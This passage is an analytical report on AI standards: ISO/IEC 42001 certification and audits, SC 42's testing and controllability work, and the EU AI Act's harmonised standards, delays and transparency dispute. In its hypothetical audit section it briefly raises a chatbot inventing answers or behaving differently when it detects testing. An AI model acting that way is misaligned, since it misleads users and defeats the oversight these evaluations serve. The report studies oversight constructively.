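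The last explanation is that companies that would lose money from a standard weaken it, leave the committee or decline to implement the result. The advertisers' withdrawal from Do Not Track is strong evidence for this. However, almost any outcome suits somebody, so the explanation is informative only if analysts identify the likely losers in advance and show that they control the implementation. GPC fits the explanation less well, because some of the newspapers that backed it also sell advertising.

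## ISO and IEC write AI standards about management, 2017 to 2026

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, spent its first years on vocabulary and reports. It later produced ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. An auditor who checks a company against this standard mostly reads records and talks to staff, whereas an investigator can test from outside whether a website reacts to Global Privacy Control.

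### How SC 42 began

SC 42 belongs to JTC 1, the committee that ISO and IEC share for information technology. At a JTC 1 meeting in Russia in October 2017, 18 national standards bodies, including those of China, Germany, India and the United States, voted unanimously to create SC 42. In the founding papers, IEC (2017) cited the concerns of governments and society, the prospect of regulation, and a need for standards "to facilitate communication about artificial intelligence". The American standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat. Wael Diab has chaired SC 42 from the start, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027.

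SC 42's scope is to lead JTC 1's standards work on AI and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications, for example in health or finance. The scope does not mention safety. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) describes general standards that other communities can use, and includes "providing building blocks" among the subcommittee's tasks.

JTC 1 had recommended that SC 42 also cover "societal concerns", but ISO's management board at first excluded them. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's meeting history (2024), SC 42 used its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, to ask the board to lift the exclusion. It conceded that the term was very broad and partly outside JTC 1's field. The board agreed to the request within weeks.

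The main documents followed in roughly this order:

| Document | Subject | Early step | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Concepts and vocabulary | First draft, 2018 | 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness | Project approved, October 2018 | 2020 |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias | Project approved, October 2018 | 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on risk management | German proposal, 2018 | 2023 |
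| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Project plan, October 2020 | December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for auditors | Ballot agreed, late 2022 | July 2025 |

"TR" stands for technical report, which gives information but contains no requirements to conform to. The risk management standard offers only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 was the first document in the table that a company could be certified to.

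### Why national delegations agree on words and processes

National bodies vote on SC 42's documents, and by September 2025 the committee had 49 full members and 26 observers. ISO and IEC aim for consensus, meaning that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point. Consensus is much easier to reach on a text that commits nobody to a contested value. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that countries can disagree even about physical safety, let alone fairness. Delegates from very different political systems can all accept that a company should assess how its product affects people, but they would probably not agree on how much unequal treatment is too much.

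SC 42's work on bias fits this pattern. After the 2021 report, it published a technical specification in 2024 that offers techniques for reducing unwanted bias throughout a system's life. The specification's published scope does not include a limit on how much bias may remain. A single country can set such a limit more easily. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for employment, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest selection rate is a warning sign of discrimination.

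Immature science is another reason. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation by NIST, the US government's measurement institute, sorts topics by how ready they are for standards. It puts terminology and methods for testing AI in the most urgent and most ready group. Test datasets need more scientific work, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, needs "significant foundational work". This explains why SC 42 has no standard that requires a model to be interpretable. It explains the lack of agreed tests less well, although testing methods that are ready now may not have been ready in 2018.

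Management standards also start from a template. ISO's standards for quality, information security and AI management share clause numbers, titles and core text. To produce ISO/IEC 42001, ISO and IEC therefore only had to add the parts specific to AI, and they published it about three years after approving the project plan.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements.

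| Clause | What the organisation must do | Records an auditor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities and AI systems the management system covers | Statement of scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | AI policy |
| 6. Planning | Decide which risks are acceptable, then plan how to assess and treat risks and effects on people | Risk processes, statement of applicability, objectives |
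| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff | Evidence of competence |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals or after big changes | Results of risk and impact assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review the system | Measurements, audit results, reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes | Each failure and what the organisation did about it |

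Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. They are divided into nine groups, covering matters such as data, suppliers, users and the stages of a system's life. Many of the controls require the organisation to define or document something, for example where its data came from or how it will tell users about incidents. Others require more than documentation, such as giving people a way to report harm and keeping event logs at least while the system is in use.

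An organisation does not have to use all 38 controls. It compares its own measures with the list and writes a statement of applicability, which names the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can leave out a control if, for example, its risk assessment did not identify a need for it, and it can also design its own. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate with quite different controls, and they must show these to outsiders only "as appropriate".

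The control closest to a model's behaviour is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. The organisation must define how it will test its system and specify criteria for using those tests. The accompanying guidance suggests setting acceptable error rates but gives no figures. If the system misses the criteria, the guidance recommends that the organisation reconsider or manage the deficiencies, including in its "performance requirements". This seems to allow a company to relax a requirement its product has failed.

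The standard's own example of a measure is the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error in one number. Suppose a filter has to catch dangerous messages. If TP is the number of dangerous messages it catches, FP the number of harmless ones it flags and FN the number of dangerous ones it misses, then:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose two filters are each tested on the same 100 dangerous messages, along with some harmless ones. Filter A catches 80 of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, so its F1 score is 160 / 200 = 0.80. Filter B catches 95 and wrongly flags 60, so its F1 score is 190 / 255 = 0.75. Filter A has the better score but misses four times as many dangerous messages. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides whether F1 is the right measure and what score is high enough. These decisions affect safety and are not purely technical.

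### A chatbot company's audit

A hypothetical company of 60 people sells a chatbot that answers insurance customers' questions. It builds the chatbot on a larger developer's language model, and wants a certificate because some insurers buy only from certified suppliers.

The audit has two stages. An auditor first reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready, and then checks whether the staff do what the documents describe. The records might look like this:

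- The **statement of scope** covers the chatbot but not the software that the company uses to sort job applications.
- The **risk assessment** includes the possibility that the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers flood damage. To treat this risk, the company passes all questions about open claims to a human.
- The **statement of applicability** leaves out the control on preparing data, because the company trains no models of its own.
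- The **impact assessment** considers customers who read English poorly.
- The **test record** sets a limit of 5% wrong answers on a set of 500 questions. In the latest test the chatbot got 19 wrong, or 3.8%.

The auditor also sees training certificates, the results of internal audits, minutes of the management review and a log of complaints. While following one complaint through the files, the auditor finds that the company released an update in March without running the test its own procedure requires. This is a nonconformity, so the company has to correct it, look for the cause and keep a record of both.

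So the audit can catch a real failure. But suppose the company had set its limit at 15%, and the chatbot had got 70 of the 500 questions wrong. That is 14%, and the company could still pass, provided that the limit was consistent with its risk criteria and management had accepted the remaining risk. The auditor can also complete the audit without answering several questions that a customer might care about:

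- Is 5% low enough for people who are deciding whether to make a claim?
- Do the 500 test questions resemble the ones that customers ask?
- Does the chatbot admit when it doesn't know, or does it invent an answer?
- Does it behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it?

A good auditor may well raise some of these points. The standard requires valid measurement methods and a commitment to meet applicable legal requirements, so an auditor could object to a test set that was obviously too easy. Two competent auditors would agree that the March test was missing, but they could disagree about how easy is too easy. The company also writes most of the evidence itself, as PIP did.

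### Rules for auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify who is competent to audit an AI company. ISO/IEC (2025) addressed this in ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for certification bodies. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, how long an audit must take, and when a certifier suspends or withdraws a certificate. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that specific competence criteria are needed because this is a new certification market.

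Audit time matters because a certifier that competes on price has a reason to hurry. A late draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) based audit time partly on the number of people involved in the life cycle of the organisation's AI, with factors for adjusting the result. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many procedures there are to check, but a poor one to how much harm a system could do, since a small team can run a very capable model.

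These rules should make certificates more comparable, because a qualified auditor is more likely to notice that a test is missing or meaningless. But under these rules, even an auditor who is an expert in language models still has to apply the criteria that the company chose.

### Who holds certificates

Several large AI companies announced certificates before the rules for auditors came out. Amazon Web Services announced certification in November 2024 for four of its services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from various developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025. Microsoft later announced one covering Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software.

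Anyone relying on such a certificate needs to read its scope. The organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system, and if it is part of a larger company, the requirements apply only to the part of the company inside those boundaries. For example, a certificate that covers four cloud services provides no evidence about a fifth. Even when a product is in scope, a customer can easily mistake the certificate for a finding that the model is honest or safe.

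No general law requires these companies to hold a certificate, so the pressure to get one comes mostly from customers. If a company fails an audit, the certifier can withdraw its certificate, and customers may then switch to another supplier, but the certifier cannot stop the company from selling its product.

### Two ideas of risk

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk, and ISO already had a risk management standard for AI. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found that ISO's idea of risk centres on an organisation's objectives, while the Act's centres on harm to people.

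ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A company must identify the risks that help it achieve its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights.

At the chatbot company, a risk in ISO's sense can differ from a harm to customers. If an overcautious chatbot sends too many customers to human staff, the company may miss its cost target, which is a risk in ISO's sense although it harms no customer. If the chatbot occasionally persuades someone to drop a valid £200 claim, and these people almost never find out, the company's objectives may hardly suffer, but the customers lose money each time.

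ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to consider consequences for individuals and societies when it analyses risks, and to carry out a separate impact assessment that includes foreseeable misuse. A note also permits the company to adopt the definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards. That definition is nearly identical to the AI Act's. But the company decides which definition suits its situation and how much risk is acceptable, so a regulator cannot infer from a certificate that the company put preventing harm to people first.

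The finding matters because a European standard can give a presumption of conformity only if it supports the law's idea of risk. The European committee wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard, which Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026), publishes as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but the "EN" label alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

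### The case for process standards

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), presents the main defence of this approach. Companies buy and sell parts of AI systems across borders, and national laws on AI differ. An international standard gives them a common way of working that doesn't depend on any one country's rules, and standards bodies review it regularly. The ICC calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "cornerstone" of these standards. The ICC represents businesses, which have an obvious interest in avoiding different requirements in each country, but the merits of the argument don't depend on who makes it. India's adoption of the text without changes is some evidence that the approach works.

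A process standard can also apply to almost any organisation. A hospital that uses AI to read scans and a bank that uses it to detect fraud can both assess risks, test their systems and investigate failures, though they could not be held to the same error rate.

The process requirements have also remained usable as AI has changed. SC 42 approved the plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and a company can apply the standard's clauses to a chatbot today. The vocabulary standard, published in 2022, needed updating sooner, and SC 42 has since been working on an amendment for generative AI, according to NIST. A numerical limit designed for the image classifiers of 2020 would probably be of little use for a language model.

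These are good arguments for having a process standard but weaker ones for relying on it, because ISO/IEC 42001 has lasted partly by leaving out the model's behaviour. The ICC also makes the standard sound somewhat stricter than it is. It writes that organisations with high-risk systems "must implement controls at a system level", and gives impact assessments and responsible design as examples. The standard requires an impact assessment, but a company can leave out many of the other controls if it justifies doing so.

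Management requirements may still make products safer. A company that has to record its failures and look for their causes will probably fix some problems it would otherwise have ignored. But it is hard to know how large this effect is, because companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful than others.

### Controllability, robustness, logging and testing

SC 42 has also worked on documents that are closer to what an AI system does.

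| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published in April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Part 1 published in 2021 and part 2 in 2023; SC 42 agreed in 2023 to ballot part 3 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Not yet published in September 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing | Several parts still in preparation or planned in September 2025 |

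Controllability is the ability of a person or another system to intervene in what an AI system is doing. ISO/IEC (2024) describes TS 8200 as a "basic framework" of principles, characteristics and approaches for controllability. It covers whether an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what that transfer requires, and how to handle uncertainty during it. In a self-driving car, for example, the driver has to know what the car is doing, take over in time and cope with the seconds when it may be unclear who is steering. An engineer could use the framework to describe such a handover precisely, but the published scope sets no maximum handover time or minimum success rate.

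The 24029 series concerns robustness, which roughly means that a neural network keeps performing well when its inputs change. Part 1 is an overview, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. A tester might show a network a thousand slightly altered pictures of a stop sign, whereas a formal proof can establish that no alteration below a certain size will change the answer. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a test, but someone has to choose that size, and proofs are much harder to produce for very large networks. A robust network can also be wrong, since it can give the same wrong answer for every version of a picture.

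Logs provide evidence after something has gone wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires logs while a system is in use, but leaves most of the details to the organisation. A common logging standard could help investigators compare logs from different companies, but they would still have to judge whether a system should have done what its log shows.

The 42119 series is the most ambitious of these projects. In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 planned to work over the next 12 months on an ontology, a structured set of terms for software testing. Its three-year plan included an introduction to the series and a part on machine learning systems that do not learn during use. Its plan for five years or more included testing systems that do keep learning, which is a slow schedule given how fast AI changes. Two further parts concern red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

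None of these documents appears to set a general pass mark for an AI system's behaviour, so one has to come from a law, a customer or the developer.

SC 42 is also working on ISO/IEC 42007, which covers schemes for assessing whether AI systems conform to requirements. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record its support for a joint group with ISO's conformity assessment committee. Such a scheme could apply to a product itself, so an assessor might one day run a red-teaming test from the 42119 series on the imaginary company's chatbot. The scheme's owner would first have to decide how many successful attacks a product could allow and still pass.

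## The AI Act asks CEN and CENELEC for requirements on AI systems, 2021 to 2025

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, mostly leaves others to set the pass marks that SC 42's standards omit. The Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and people to be able to oversee it "effectively", but it defines neither word. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes these requirements as deliberately abstract and therefore hard to implement, which is why legislators gave standards a key role. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

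A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in the Act's Annex III. That list includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, border control and identifying people by their faces.

### Ten areas and their draft standards

The Commission sent its first request for standards, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, about a year before the Act became law. In June 2025 it replaced that request with C(2025)3871, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*. The new request kept the ten areas and matched them to the final text of the Act. It also reset the deadline because the work was running late.

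| Area | Article of the Act | What the Act requires, in brief | Standard ("pr" marks a draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks | prEN 18228 |
| Data | 10 | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | 12 | Record events automatically | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | 13 | Explain the system and its limits to the organisation that uses it | prEN 18229-2 |
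| Human oversight | 14 | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | Reach an appropriate level and declare it | prEN 18229-4 |
| Robustness | 15 | Cope with errors and faults | prEN 18229-5 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Resist attacks | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | Run a documented quality system | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Check compliance before sale | prEN 18285 |

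Most of these numbers come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list that Luxembourg's standards body issued that July. The accuracy and robustness parts appear in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the project lists of DIN, the German standards body. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

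None of the ten areas deals specifically with deception. An assessor who checks a system's accuracy or the information that comes with it might find that the system misleads people, but the Commission did not request a test for deception.

### Why ISO's standards were not enough

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standards work relies on international standards where possible, and CEN-CENELEC lists adopting them among JTC 21's tasks. Adopting them would have saved years, but the 2025 request allowed it only if a standard was compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and obligations, and with "Union values and principles".

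The European Commission checked ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and rejected it, so JTC 21 had to write EN 18286. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited differences between the standard and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of a management system.

For logging, SC 42 and JTC 21 instead developed a joint standard, ISO/IEC 24970, under international leadership. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, the standard is expected to support at least part of Article 12 if the Commission approves. Agreement is probably easier on logging because two countries can record a rejected visa application in the same format without agreeing on who should get a visa.

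### What the Commission wanted instead

The request required technical specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance with the Act, test methods, and "objectively verifiable criteria". Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirement the standard doesn't cover. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

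For its final review, the Commission will use a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Its requirements are quite close to this report's idea of a criterion. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. ISO/IEC 42001 would do badly on the last point, and so would EN 18286, because Article 17 itself sets requirements for an organisation.

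The request also allowed "process-based" specifications and required verifiable criteria only "where applicable". It tied the standards to the state of the art, which it defined as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. This definition is sensible for a rule that thousands of companies have to follow, but it makes methods still at the research stage unlikely to become requirements soon.

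About a dozen officials used the checklist in February 2025 to review all the drafts. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

The other novelty was fundamental rights. Earlier product standards dealt mainly with physical harm. The AI standards also have to help reduce risks to rights such as privacy and equal treatment, so the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection. The dataset draft shows the difficulty, because it defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had suspected of being as much a legal or moral question as a mathematical one. The draft on bias covers only bias that the system's provider or user did not intend, so it doesn't help much against deliberate discrimination.

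### Accuracy: a metric without a level

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. In the request, the Commission defined accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of correct answers.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose a public authority uses a system to help decide whose benefits to stop for suspected fraud. It runs the system on 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and, by mistake, 1,980 of the 99,000 honest ones. It classifies 97,820 claims correctly, so its statistical accuracy is 97.8%, while a program that never flagged anyone would score 99% and detect no fraud.

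Of the 2,780 people the system flags, 71% are honest. That error rate may be acceptable if a caseworker reads every file before stopping a payment, because the system has narrowed 100,000 files to fewer than 3,000 and still found most of the fraud. If the payments stop automatically, 1,980 honest people lose their income. The system and its scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the level is appropriate.

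A standard can still define the metrics, specify how to measure them and require the provider to declare the results. An authority can then show that a declared figure is false by repeating the test, and two assessors would agree on the finding. This makes accurate reporting enforceable, but not any particular level of performance.

The Commission invited the committee to go further where justified, by setting metrics for particular kinds of system and measuring them against "suitably defined levels". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers both exam grading and border control can hardly set one error rate for both. More specialised standards can at least specify how to measure accuracy, and the committee has been working on evaluation methods for computer vision and natural language processing.

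Progress on accuracy has also been slow. In February 2026, one draft covered both accuracy and robustness. The committee later split them into separate projects, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both.

### Human oversight: a button and the person next to it

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

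DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on human oversight, turns oversight into separate functions, with clauses on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. An inspector can check functions like these in minutes. For example, the inspector can let a hiring system reject a test applicant, press "override" and confirm that the applicant is back on the list.

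Finding out whether the recruiter would ever press the button is much harder. Suppose the recruiter reviews 2,000 recommendations a week. An experimenter could mix in 100 that are known to be wrong and count how many the recruiter overrides. If the recruiter overrides 95, the oversight is working, but if they override only 20, there is very little oversight even though the button works. The result also depends on the recruiter's workload and training, and on whether their manager complains about delays. The employer controls these conditions, while most of the Act's design requirements fall on the provider, which may have no contact with the recruiter.

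JTC 21's draft has clauses on testing for automation bias, on overload, on how quickly a person has to react and on measures that the provider leaves to the organisation using the system. It also covers cases in which nobody could intervene in time, and has a category of measures for reviewing decisions afterwards. For a system that adjusts an electricity network many times a second, such review may be the only oversight available.

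Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Software can hold back the result until both have signed off, and the draft has a clause on preventing unreviewed results by technical means. An inspector can easily test whether the block works, but it is harder to establish whether the second reviewer looked at the face or just copied the first reviewer's answer. The draft has a separate clause on reviewers' independence.

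### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable". The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The provider therefore decides, but it must have a policy for setting the criteria, consider the state of the art, and judge each remaining risk as well as the overall remaining risk. The draft concerns harm to people and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, is not meant for managing risks to the organisation. Its annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is only informative.

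A company that sells an exam-grading system might decide that it is acceptable to give one script in 200 too low a grade. An assessor can test whether the system meets that limit but has no agreed basis for saying the limit should be one in 2,000. Students who miss a university place because of a wrong grade might prefer the stricter limit. For smoke alarms, by contrast, a committee set a minimum loudness of 85 dB(A), which every manufacturer has to meet.

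The draft's approach is reasonable for a standard that covers every high-risk use, and a committee of engineers would have little authority to decide how many wrong grades a student should accept. Still, the legislature has left that judgement to the committee, and the committee has left it to the company. If the Commission lists the standard, a company that follows it will also gain the presumption of conformity, so an authority that considers one in 200 too many would have to make the case against it.

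### Who checks

For most systems in Annex III, the provider also does the checking. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets it use a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system meets Articles 9 to 15.
3. It verifies that the design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
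4. It signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

Biometric systems are the main exception in Annex III. Their providers can use internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission may write itself. Otherwise they generally need a notified body. Following a listed standard would thus let the maker of a face recognition system avoid an outside assessment. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products already requires.

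Self-assessment is normal in European product law, and an honest company may know its system better than an outside auditor could. It is also cheaper for small firms, whose costs the Commission told the standards bodies to consider. But the provider sets the acceptable level of risk, chooses the accuracy metric, runs the tests, writes the records and signs the declaration. Unlike PIP, it doesn't have to accept even occasional visits from an outside auditor.

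National authorities can later ask for the documentation, order corrections, take a system off the market and impose fines. The standards affect how well they can check compliance. If a standard requires a dated test with a stated method and result, an official can check that the test is documented and repeat it. But a standard may require only that the provider consider a risk, in which case the documentation may contain just a statement that the provider did so.

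### Should a standards committee decide questions about rights?

Legal scholars worried about this from the beginning. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, and that the standards bodies lacked experience with fundamental rights. Parliaments and courts normally decide when an interference with a right is justified, and must give their reasons in public.

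In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, complained about who sits on the committee to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Commission's summary, the group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law after the *James Elliott* judgment, so the Commission must ensure the process is open. The group called the work "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and improve the balance of interests.

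Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, by contrast, working documents should stay inside the participating organisations. Participants who use what they hear in meetings may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information is in the official minutes. In their defence, the standards bodies noted that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, and that JTC 21 has done more than usual to inform people, through its own website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee's secretariat told EU governments that participants came from more than 20 countries and included small businesses, researchers, consumers and campaign groups. It added that many of the experts were new to writing standards and that including different views takes time.

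The Commission defended the industry's role more directly, arguing that companies are the main users of the standards and have the technical knowledge to write them. It said that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems. This is a fair objection to adopting those rules in full, but a weak one to publishing affiliations, because publication would not stop companies from taking part.

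The members' affiliations are hard to establish. The Commission had told the campaigners in August 2025 that it held no documents showing them, and the membership list on the committee's platform gives only the national body that appointed each person. The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC's newsletter cautions that they may not be representative. Part of the complaint was that an independent expert might also be a consultant with corporate clients. Both sides would struggle to prove their case unless the committee published affiliations.

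A headcount would not measure influence, because writing standards takes years of meetings and a large company can pay someone to attend all of them. The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. The consumer group, ANEC, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. The environmental group is much less active on AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This weakens the claim that a few large companies control the standards work, although small AI companies don't necessarily want stricter rules either.

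The Commission's main safeguard is its own review of a standard before listing it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and it could write common specifications itself, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It also maintained that it may not interfere with technical content as long as a standard follows EU law and matches the Act's requirements. This division between legal review and technical content works well for the temperature at which a laboratory washes a dummy's clothes, but less well for a metric of representativeness, which is technical content and also affects whom a system treats fairly.

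### The Ombudsman's answer

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and wrote to the Commission asking for documents as well as answers (Anjinho, 2025). By April 2026 she was satisfied on several points but not on openness. She noted in her letter that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but had not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

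The Commission's view was that the public's right to read a standard does not extend to drafts, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it. The public therefore gains the right to read a standard only after the choices about metrics and thresholds have been made, and has no similar right to learn who argued for them.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced non-binding suggestions that the Commission use the means it has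 to make the standards bodies more open.

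## Late European standards and the first one with legal effect, 2025 to 2026

The committee whose openness the Ombudsman examined was also well behind schedule. The Commission's first request had given CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems, and they missed that deadline. Of the requested standards that JTC 21 was drafting itself, only the one on quality management was ready for public comment in October 2025. The legal requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

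### The measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025 the board that oversees the technical work of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later it adopted two exceptional measures. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that won a positive vote at the public enquiry could be published without the usual second vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the new target as the last quarter of 2026, after the rules were due to apply.

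Some working group members objected, according to ETUC, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The objection that the measures weaken consensus has some merit. A working group normally settles disagreements while writing its own text, but under the new procedure it receives a finished draft "for information and final comments".

The change to the public enquiry may matter more. A consumer group might point out during the enquiry that a test of human oversight is far too easy. If the national bodies have voted in favour and the second vote is skipped, the committee will deal with that comment in the next version of the standard, and the Commission may list the first version in the meantime. The standards bodies had defended their closed meetings partly by saying that anyone could comment at the enquiry. That defence is weaker if the comments can't change the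 text that first gets legal force.

CEN and CENELEC called the measures temporary and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms. They also had a real problem to solve, because in November 2025 the risk management group was still working through requests to reconsider clauses it had already drafted.

### From a moving date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules until standards or other support, such as guidance, were available. The rules would start to apply some months after the Commission confirmed that this support was in place, or on fixed final dates if it had not done so by then. The European Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and kept the final dates.

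| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. Its preamble lists the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" first among the causes, but also cites member states' delay in setting up national authorities.

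Under the Commission's version, companies would not have had to comply before they knew how, unless the final date arrived first. But it would also have tied the start of a public law to the progress of a private committee, and any company on that committee that wanted to delay the rules would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove this incentive but don't ensure that the standards will exist in time. The preamble says only that the Commission should have support ready "in due time".

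The postponement also casts doubt on an old assumption of European product law, that assessors can apply a law's essential requirements without a standard. Ministers wanted requirements precise enough for this in 1985, and JTC 21's draft on quality management describes the AI Act's requirements this way. If they were that precise, late standards would have been inconvenient but probably not a reason to delay the law by 16 months.

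A grace period will prolong the delay's effects. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model under the old conditions until it significantly changes the design. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could qualify.

### What EN 18286 requires

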